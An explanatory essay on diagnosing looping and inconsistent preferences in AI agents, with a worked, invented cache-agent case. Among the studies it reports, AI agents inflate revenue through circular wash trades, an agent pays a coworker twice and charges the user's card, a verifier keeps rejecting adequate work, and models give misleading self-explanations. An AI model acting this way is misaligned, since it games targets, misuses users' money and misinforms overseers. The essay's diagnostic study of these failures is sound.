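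The triangle inequality can still fail a consistent chooser or pass a cyclic one. Suppose someone always ranks the options ABC but slips 10% of the time on the two easy pairs and 30% of the time on A against C. The left side is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1, so this person fails despite having one fixed ordering. A cyclic chooser passes if it slips more than a third of the time.

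*Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) gives another example of a false pass. Suppose a third of a group prefers A over B, B over C, and C over A. Another third has the reverse cycle, and the rest rank the options ABC. The group then chooses A over B, B over C, and A over C two thirds of the time each. The left side is only 2/3, although two thirds of the people have cyclic preferences. A single agent that switches between cycles could also pass.

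Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, is fitted to whole patterns of answers. Each person answers all three comparisons twice. The model assumes that each person's true preferences stay the same across both rounds and that slips are independent, with a separate rate for each comparison. A true cycle should then reappear in the second round, whereas a cycle caused by slips usually won't.

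If each choice has a 10% chance of being a slip, the cyclic agent gives the full cycle in both rounds with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%. An agent like the adviser, which keeps one ordering for both rounds, does so only if it makes the same slip in each round, which has probability (0.9² × 0.1)², or less than 1%. The choice proportions alone don't show this difference.

Birnbaum applied the model to 100 people's choices among eleven sets of three gambles. In one set, the first gamble paid £15, £15 or £3 with equal probability, the second always paid £10, and the third paid £27, £5 or £5 with equal probability. In this set, 26 people gave the same cycle in both rounds, and the model estimated that 51% truly had cyclic preferences. The model fitted this set poorly, because the cycle became less common after people ranked the gambles between rounds. But it fitted two other sets well, and estimated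 that 34% and 38% of people had cyclic preferences in those. So some people do seem to have cyclic preferences, at least over gambles designed to produce them.

When this model is applied to an agent, all six questions have to come in one continuation, since separate continuations may start from different priorities. But the agent can then see its first answers and copy them in the second round. Putting other work between the rounds and renaming the options should reduce copying. The model also assumes steady preferences. If an agent instead draws one of the adviser's three orderings afresh for every question, its answers form one of the two cycles in a third of rounds, even without slips. Birnbaum and Quan (2020), in *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)*, describe an extended model in which true preferences drift over time and answers also contain errors.

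### Several orderings in one language model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether language models behave more like the adviser or like one ordering with noise. Seven open-weight models compared every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks: picking the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers used four wordings, presented each pair in both orders, and labelled the options with random letters.

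Their test uses strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time, this requires

*p*(A over C) ≥ max [*p*(A over B), *p*(B over C)]

GPT-OSS-20B made circular choices. It sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers measured how far each model's choices fell short of consistency on average, then compared this with choices simulated from a single ordering plus independent noise. The models fell short by more than the simulations, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. The typical excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, so some violations are detectable but tiny.

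Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true under their definition, in which every option has one fixed score and the noise is independent and identically distributed, but not for the broader class of models in which the chooser can draw a different ordering each time. The adviser always has a consistent ordering, yet she chooses A over C only a third of the time, where strong transitivity requires at least two thirds. A single ordering can also violate it if some pairs have more noise than others, as in the example with 30% slips. Their result therefore rules out a single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise. It doesn't show that the models' preferences are cyclic, and they don't claim it does.

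Their own explanation is a mixture in which the language model picks one of up to five sets of scores, each with a fixed probability, and then usually chooses the item with the higher score. To test this, they hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on them. The mixture matched or beat a single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on car dilemmas and half-lives and little or no gain on jokes and city populations. One ordering was enough for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks.

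A model can have several orderings without having several sets of values, because it may be confused about a fact. Cities have only one correct ranking by population, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, 41st in its main ordering and third in two others, which together accounted for 41% of its choices. The cache agent could likewise have several orderings because it is unsure how much the cache helps, so the test of its preferences has to start with the facts.

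Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise correlated across comparisons could look like a mixture, and that nobody has checked the inferred orderings against the models' reasoning or internal activity.

### Does a change of ordering count as a reversal?

The adviser ranks A above B on Monday and B above A on Wednesday because she wants a short walk on both days and her location has changed. It would be odd to say that her preference reversed. The same is true of an agent that prefers the cache on during heavy traffic and off at night.

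Nothing relevant changes between the wavering cache agent's switches, so a change in circumstances can't justify them. The agent reverses its preference between "on" and "off", though its preferences aren't cyclic, because each of its orderings is consistent. If it gives something up for each switch, it is as certain to lose as an agent with cyclic preferences.

How often an agent reverses its preference depends on how often its ordering changes, as well as on how many orderings it has. Suppose an agent draws one of the adviser's three orderings before every decision between A and B. It picks A two thirds of the time, so two consecutive choices differ with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 44%. An agent that draws one ordering at the start of a run and keeps it never reverses during that run. Both agents give the same proportions when a researcher asks each question in a fresh conversation, as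 Chawla and colleagues did, so the mixtures in that study are not evidence that a model changes its ordering in the middle of a task.

### A loop between conflicting aims

Conflicting aims could plausibly cause a real preference loop. Suppose the user asks the cache agent for the fastest service and the freshest data, without saying how to trade one off against the other. When the cache is off, the agent gives more weight to the slow responses and turns it on, but then it gives more weight to the old data and turns it off again. It knows the figures for both settings, can state both aims, and predicts its tools' output correctly. It keeps switching even when the settings are renamed and reordered, and it accepts a minute of downtime for every change.

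If the agent behaved like this at many frozen states, preference reversal would be the best diagnosis. If the cause were memory loss, a false belief or copying, at least one of the earlier changes should have helped, and an indifferent agent wouldn't accept the downtime. The engineer could then look for further support by adding a rule for the trade-off, such as "Data may be up to two minutes old; within that limit, choose the faster setting." The rule doesn't name a setting, so the agent has to apply it to the facts. In other continuations, the engineer could set the limit to ten seconds. An agent with an unsettled trade-off should stop with the cache on under the two-minute limit and off under the ten-second limit, whereas an agent that copies earlier text should keep alternating under both.

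The task would be partly to blame, because the user gave two aims and no way to rank them. A person might waver too, but would probably notice after a few rounds and either ask the user or pick one setting, and an agent could do the same.

No published agent run seems to meet all of these conditions. The closest reports concern goal drift, which *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task. A common example in multi-agent systems is a verifier that keeps rejecting work that already meets the user's request, because it gives too much weight to its own aim of admitting only answers beyond doubt. The work may then pass back and forth between the worker and the verifier for a long time, even though neither agent's preference changes.

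Agents have also traded in circles without cyclic preferences. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market, two GPT-6 Astra agents each ran a roasting company with a revenue target, and they sold coffee to each other at inflated prices. In one proposed deal, each would buy the other's 30 kilograms at $1,000 a kilogram, about 33 times what consumers would pay. Such a swap leaves both companies with about the same coffee but adds to their recorded revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5, facing the same target, declined the deal. An observer who looked only at the coffee would miss that the circular trades served a stable aim.

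*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) provides more evidence that models don't trade off competing aims at a steady rate. It gave eight models six kinds of trade-off, in which they could score more points by giving up something else, and varied the intensity of the scenario. Intensity had a statistically significant effect on the choice in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off. The estimated point at which the model changed its choice fell within the tested range in only 15 of those 23. But the models weren't necessarily inconsistent in the other 25 combinations, because a model that always protects one aim would also show no effect of intensity.

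Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that Chadwick and colleagues built money pumps against language models in 2025. Models have changed a lot since then, and no one seems to have published such a test of the leading models of late 2026. *AI Revealed Preferences* reports that more capable models had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 across 20 models on a set of Quora questions. The correlation was somewhat weaker without the models that had a strong position bias. Andrews also describes a study in which models that used more reasoning violated the axioms of rational choice much less often.

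### Why single choices may not predict long runs

Most of these experiments test one choice at a time, which differs from how an agent chooses during a long run. Buchanan and Foster limited models to a single-token answer, which they compare to fast, intuitive judgement in people. An agent can reason at length before it edits a file. That reasoning may lead it to notice that it is about to undo its own work, or may convince it to do so.

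An agent in a long run can also see its earlier choices. A model that gives cyclic answers in three separate conversations might refuse the third trade of a money pump once it sees the first two in its context. Conversely, a model that picks the same setting in every fresh conversation can alternate in a long run because it copies the pattern of its earlier choices. Abels and colleagues found that preferences measured with standard economic tests didn't consistently predict choices in other games, which is another reason for caution.

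Inconsistency in single choices would also produce a different kind of loop from the cache agent's. Suppose a model chooses "on" in 90% of fresh conversations. If it made each decision in a run independently at that rate, it would change the setting 18% of the time and keep the cache on for most of the run, whereas the cache agent changed the setting on all sixteen occasions.

A test of a particular loop should therefore give the agent the same choices it faced in that run, with the run's history in the context. The continuations should last several rounds, because an agent that turns the cache off once and leaves it off has changed its choice but isn't in a loop.

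## A worked diagnosis from first log to verdict

Suppose an engineer has the cache agent's log, with its sixteen edits, sixteen test runs and unchanged file. In this version of the case, the test command runs a stale build, a copy of the service made before the first edit, so the cache was off in every test. The engineer doesn't know this yet. All figures for the cache agent are invented.

The table shows what each possible cause predicts. An asterisk marks a prediction that at least one other cause shares.

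| Test | Lost record | False belief | Copying | Preference reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a neutral note | Loops* | Loops* | Loops* | Loops* |
| Reword past commands | Loops* | Loops* | Stops | Loops* |
| Restore the full history | Stops | Loops* | Loops* | Loops* |
| Add a true note about the build | Loops* | Stops | Loops* | Loops* |
| Make all three repairs at once | Stops* | Stops* | Stops* | Loops |
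| Offer a direct choice, with full facts, at two frozen states | Same choice* | Same choice* | Same choice* | Opposite choices |

"Stops" means looping falls well below its usual rate. Only a cell without an asterisk can identify a single cause. Preference reversal has no such cell until the last two rows, so the failure of any one repair is little evidence for it. Even the fifth row is weak evidence, because looping from a cause missing from the table could also continue after all three repairs.

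### Choosing the order of tests

The engineer starts with the checks that need no reruns. The harness code shows that the model requested every edit. The saved contexts show frequent compactions, and some summaries mention only one of the two settings, so a lost record could well be the cause. The engineer then compares the tools' replies with the actual state of the files and the service.

That comparison is useful even when every tool has reported success. In the AgentCE-Bench runs that Pakhomov and colleagues drew on, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, and in 393 of these the environment held a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as set. Error messages can mislead too. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment went through, but the tool returned a server error. In one attempt,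 the agent checked its payments before continuing. In another, it paid the same coworker twice, ran out of balance, and paid the last coworker with the user's card. A failed payment would have produced the same error message, so the agent could only tell whether to retry by checking the account.

The build the cache agent was testing is an hour older than the agent's first edit. This makes a false belief a likely cause of the loop, but an agent copying its earlier text could also loop while testing a stale build, so the engineer still has to check whether correcting the belief ends the loop.

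Reruns take much more compute than reading files. If each continuation can last 30 steps, five groups of 40 may take 6,000 model calls, whereas sampling only the next action takes 200. In *Beyond Skill Evolution*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this shorter test to find faults in how a harness manages context. They keep the run fixed up to one decision, edit the context, and compare the actions the model chooses. When they removed this test from their system, its score on 26 held-out terminal tasks fell from 43% to 35%, though the drop may be due to chance because each task was attempted only once. A change in the next action doesn't show that the loop will end, so the short test is best for deciding which full reruns to do first.

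Which cause to test first depends on the cost of each test as well as the probability of each cause. If there is only one fault, the tests are reliable, and the engineer stops when one succeeds, running the tests from highest to lowest *p*/*c* minimizes the average cost, where *p* is the probability of the cause and *c* is the cost of its test. For example, a lost record might have a probability of 0.5 and a false belief 0.3, but restoring the full history to test for a lost record might cost twice as much as testing the belief because the contexts are long. Testing the belief first then costs 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.4 units on average, compared with 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 for the other order.

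The engineer also considers how many causes a test could exclude. If the loop continues after all three repairs are applied at once, a single group of 40 gives evidence against three causes, but if the loop stops, the engineer must still separate them. That combined test is a good start when preference reversal is a serious suspect. Here the engineer tests the repairs separately because the stale build is such a strong lead. The direct choice comes last because it needs two frozen states and its result means little while the agent has the wrong facts.

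### Running the groups

The true note reads, "The test command runs an old build of the service, which has the cache off regardless of the configuration file." It doesn't list the settings the agent has tried. The neutral note is the same length and is about the last backup. The harness reinserts each note after every compaction, so neither can fail just because a summary omitted it. Compaction is off in the group with the full history.

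A continuation counts as looping if the agent changes the setting at least four times within 30 steps. An agent that learns about the build may need up to three changes to test both settings properly and keep the better one.

For two groups of 40 with looping rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a rough 95% interval for the difference is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/40 + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/40]

| Change to the context | Continuations that loop | Compared with | Drop in points | 95% interval |
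|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 40 (60%) | | | |
| Neutral note | 23 of 40 (58%) | No change | 2.5 | −19 to 24 |
| Past commands reworded | 22 of 40 (55%) | No change | 5 | −17 to 27 |
| Full history restored | 20 of 40 (50%) | No change | 10 | −12 to 32 |
| True note about the build | 5 of 40 (12%) | Neutral note | 45 | 27 to 63 |

The true note clearly reduces looping. The results for rewording and for the full history are less clear, because a comparison between groups of 40 can reliably detect only differences of about 30 points or more, so copying might still account for a quarter of the continuations. The engineer should call both results "unresolved", which Pakhomov and colleagues treat as a separate verdict, neither a weak positive nor evidence of no effect.

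Looping is 37.5 points lower with the true note than with the full history (interval 19 to 56), so even if the missing history matters, the false belief matters more. The full history has no control of the same length. The engineer would need one before crediting the history with a benefit, and the extra length might also have hidden a benefit.

Running only the true note would have been a mistake. If the full history had worked equally well, the earliest fault might have been a lost record that led to the false belief. Some repairs also work whatever the cause. The training that Chen and colleagues used in DeLoop reduced loops whether or not the earlier call was still in the context. For repeats of calls still in the context, the loop rate fell from 25.2% to 3.2%. So if this training fixed a particular loop, that would not show whether the record had been missing.

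Finally, the engineer asks the agent to choose directly between the settings. The agent gets the true note and measurements from a fresh build, which show how old the data gets and how long the tests take (29 seconds with the cache on, 41 with it off). Twenty comparisons start where the agent originally turned the cache on and twenty where it turned it off, with the names and order of the options varied. The agent chooses the cache in 39 of the 40. A Wilson interval, which suits proportions near 100%, runs from 87% to 99.6%. Forty identical choices at one frozen state would have been much weaker evidence, because an agent with alternating priorities could choose consistently at any one point.

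### From results to odds

By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds of a false belief against a preference reversal by P(result | false belief) / P(result | reversal). Suppose the engineer starts with even odds, and a drop this large has a probability of 80% if a false belief sustains the loop and 5% if a reversal does. The 5% allows for accidents, such as the note prompting the agent to stop and report a broken test setup. The ratio is 16, so the odds become 16 to 1 in favor of a false belief.

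The direct choices are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same note might also keep an agent's priorities from changing when they otherwise would. Assume that, given the first result, nearly unanimous choices are 90% likely under a false belief and 30% likely under a reversal. The odds in favour of a false belief then triple to 48 to 1. For an engineer who initially thought a reversal four times as likely as a false belief, they would end at 12 to 1.

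Calculating the odds mechanically from the loop counts greatly overstates how confident the engineer should be. If the looping rate with the note were exactly 10% under a false belief and 58% under a reversal, five loops in 40 would favour the false belief by about 59 million to 1. But this assumes the note can't reduce looping in some other way. If there is a 5% chance that it would do so under a reversal, the ratio can't exceed 1/0.05 = 20, however many continuations the engineer runs. A different kind of test would then be more useful than another thousand repeats.

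### When two faults act together

Suppose the results had been different, and each of the two repairs had failed when used alone.

| | Neutral note | True note about the build |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction on | 60% loop | 55% loop |
| Full history kept | 50% loop | 10% loop |

The agent needs both repairs, the accurate note and the full history, to compare the settings and stop. With the note alone, it rebuilds the service and tests a setting properly, but compaction then erases the result and it starts again. If it has the full history without the note, it has every test result but doesn't recognize that they all came from the same build.

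Keeping the history reduces looping by 10 points without the true note and by 45 points with it. These effects differ by 35 points, with an interval from 7 to 63. An engineer who tested each repair alone, but not both together, would see two small effects and might wrongly conclude that neither memory nor belief was at fault.

Changing two things at once is a mistake if you can't separate their effects. Adding the note "the tests used an old build, and you have already tried both settings" would probably stop this loop, but the engineer wouldn't know whether either half alone would have been enough. The engineer can find out by comparing the four groups in the table.

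With three possible repairs, testing every combination takes eight groups. A smaller design makes all three repairs, then leaves out one at a time. If the loop returns without a particular repair, that repair was necessary. But when either of two repairs is enough, leaving out one makes no difference, so both look useless. Testing each repair alone avoids this problem but misses faults that need two repairs together. If the two designs disagree, the remaining combinations are worth running.

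### When every repair fails

In another variant, 24 of 40 unedited continuations loop, and 23 of 40 still do after all three repairs together. That isn't enough to diagnose a preference reversal, even if no other candidate is left. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's design for tracing why agents do worse late in a run includes a row for the case where none of their contrasts explains the decline. Their verdict is that the design hasn't located the cause, and they add that this result gives no evidence about changes nobody tested.

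Even after every repair has failed, a preference reversal can still be less likely than not. Suppose the engineer initially gives a reversal a probability of 10%. If all the repairs would fail with 95% probability under a reversal and 20% under the other causes, their failure raises the probability of a reversal to only about 35%.

The engineer therefore looks for positive evidence. The agent chooses the cache in 36 of 40 direct comparisons at the frozen state where it originally turned the cache on, but in 5 of 40 at the later state where it turned the cache off. The difference is 77.5 percentage points, with an interval from 64 to 91. At both states the agent has the same facts and almost always predicts correctly what its tools will report. It usually refuses to accept downtime for a swap between two identical settings, but accepts a minute of downtime to make the change it currently favours.

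If such a pattern has a probability of 80% under a reversal and 10% under the causes that the repairs didn't rule out, observing it multiplies the odds of a reversal by 8, to about 4 to 1. That is a probability of 81%, which makes preference reversal the most likely explanation.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, estimated what agents in grid worlds believed and how they valued their possible moves. This information was often more reliable inside the model than in its behaviour, and changes in belief didn't consistently explain shifts in which action the model favoured. The diagnosis therefore remains in doubt, because an agent might know the facts and rank the settings consistently, yet fail to act on that ranking. Okcu and colleagues say their measurements alone can't identify the cause of a failure. The engineer's next step would be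 to find the text that changes the agent's choice, or to add an explicit rule for trading speed against fresh data.

### What the agent's own explanation is worth

Back in the main case, the engineer asks the agent why it kept switching, and it answers that it couldn't decide between speed and fresh data. That answer suggests a preference reversal. If it is correct, giving the agent a rule for the trade-off should end the loop, but 24 of 40 continuations still loop with the rule in place.

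An explanation like this can be wrong without intent to deceive. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces an explanation in a separate computation, which starts from the answer already given and may not use whatever drove the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that explanations can differ between runs on identical input. The engineer should therefore ask for the explanation many times, though a consistent answer may still be wrong.

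A model's explanations do help predict its behavior. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models make and explain judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted what each would say about a slightly different case. Seeing the explanation eliminated 11% to 37% of their errors, and a model's own explanation helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer. But 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle against active intervention. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. These were single judgments, and an explanation of thirty steps may well be less reliable.

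*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tested ways to detect misbehaviour such as flattery, cheating on coding tasks and false claims to have run code. Each method's score was the chance that it would rate a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing scores 0.5. Asking the model directly scored 0.776, while having another model read the transcript scored 0.828. A version of the same model, trained to answer questions about itself in a separate role, scored 0.907. Accurate self-reports therefore seem possible with training, but none of these tests covered why an agent was looping.

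A stuck agent's reports need particular care. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four models a task that rejected every submission and had them rate their distress from 1 to 7 with each tool call. One tool had no effect but was described as clearing "internal buffers" and restoring equilibrium. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, although no run succeeded. An agent's report that it is making progress may likewise reflect the wording of its tools.

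Giving the log to another model doesn't reliably produce a correct diagnosis. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), three older models fluently justified another agent's plainly wrong actions in 16, 16 and 19 of 20 cases, and the numbers they cited were correct. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) planted known faults of ten types in runs that had originally succeeded. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 read the transcripts and named the right type only 18% to 21% of the time. A system that checked for each type separately and kept several candidates open before deciding reached 42% to 46%. The paper's fault types include both "step loop" and overlooking relevant history. Because the second can cause the first, even a correct label may name only a symptom.

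An explanation is most useful as a source of experiments. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated why Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function whose parameters were called "max" and "min". The model made the error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". An investigation of this kind cost about $1 to $2, though an agent's long continuations would cost more. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the explanations are probably still partly wrong, so they rely on the measured effects of the edits. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) similarly uses controlled questions and varied inputs to test whether a model read its evidence correctly.

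### Writing the verdict

Before writing a verdict, the engineer has to decide whether the error is specific to the task or part of the agent's general behaviour. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this with at least three sibling tasks, which keep the suspected trigger but change the setting. If the error recurs in at least two thirds of them, the paper attributes it to the agent's general behaviour. If it recurs in none, the paper classes it as specific to the task, and anything in between is weak evidence.

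A task counts as showing the error if the error recurs in any attempt. With three attempts per task, an error that occurs in only 30% of runs would appear at least once in 66% of tasks, so an error can be labeled general without being frequent. For the cache agent, the engineer builds tasks with a stale search index, an outdated software library and an old copy of a web page. The loop recurs only with the library, which is weak evidence that the problem is general.

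The verdict could read:

> The agent probably looped mainly because it falsely believed the tests measured the current setting. Adding a true note about the stale build reduced looping from 23 of 40 continuations to 5 of 40, a drop of 45 percentage points (95% interval 27 to 63). Given the full facts at two points where it had originally made opposite choices, the agent chose the cache in 39 of 40 comparisons, so a preference reversal is unlikely. Copying and lost history had no clear effect, but either could still contribute up to about 30 percentage points. The five remaining loops are unexplained. This verdict applies to this model and harness on this task; the loop recurred in one of three related tasks.
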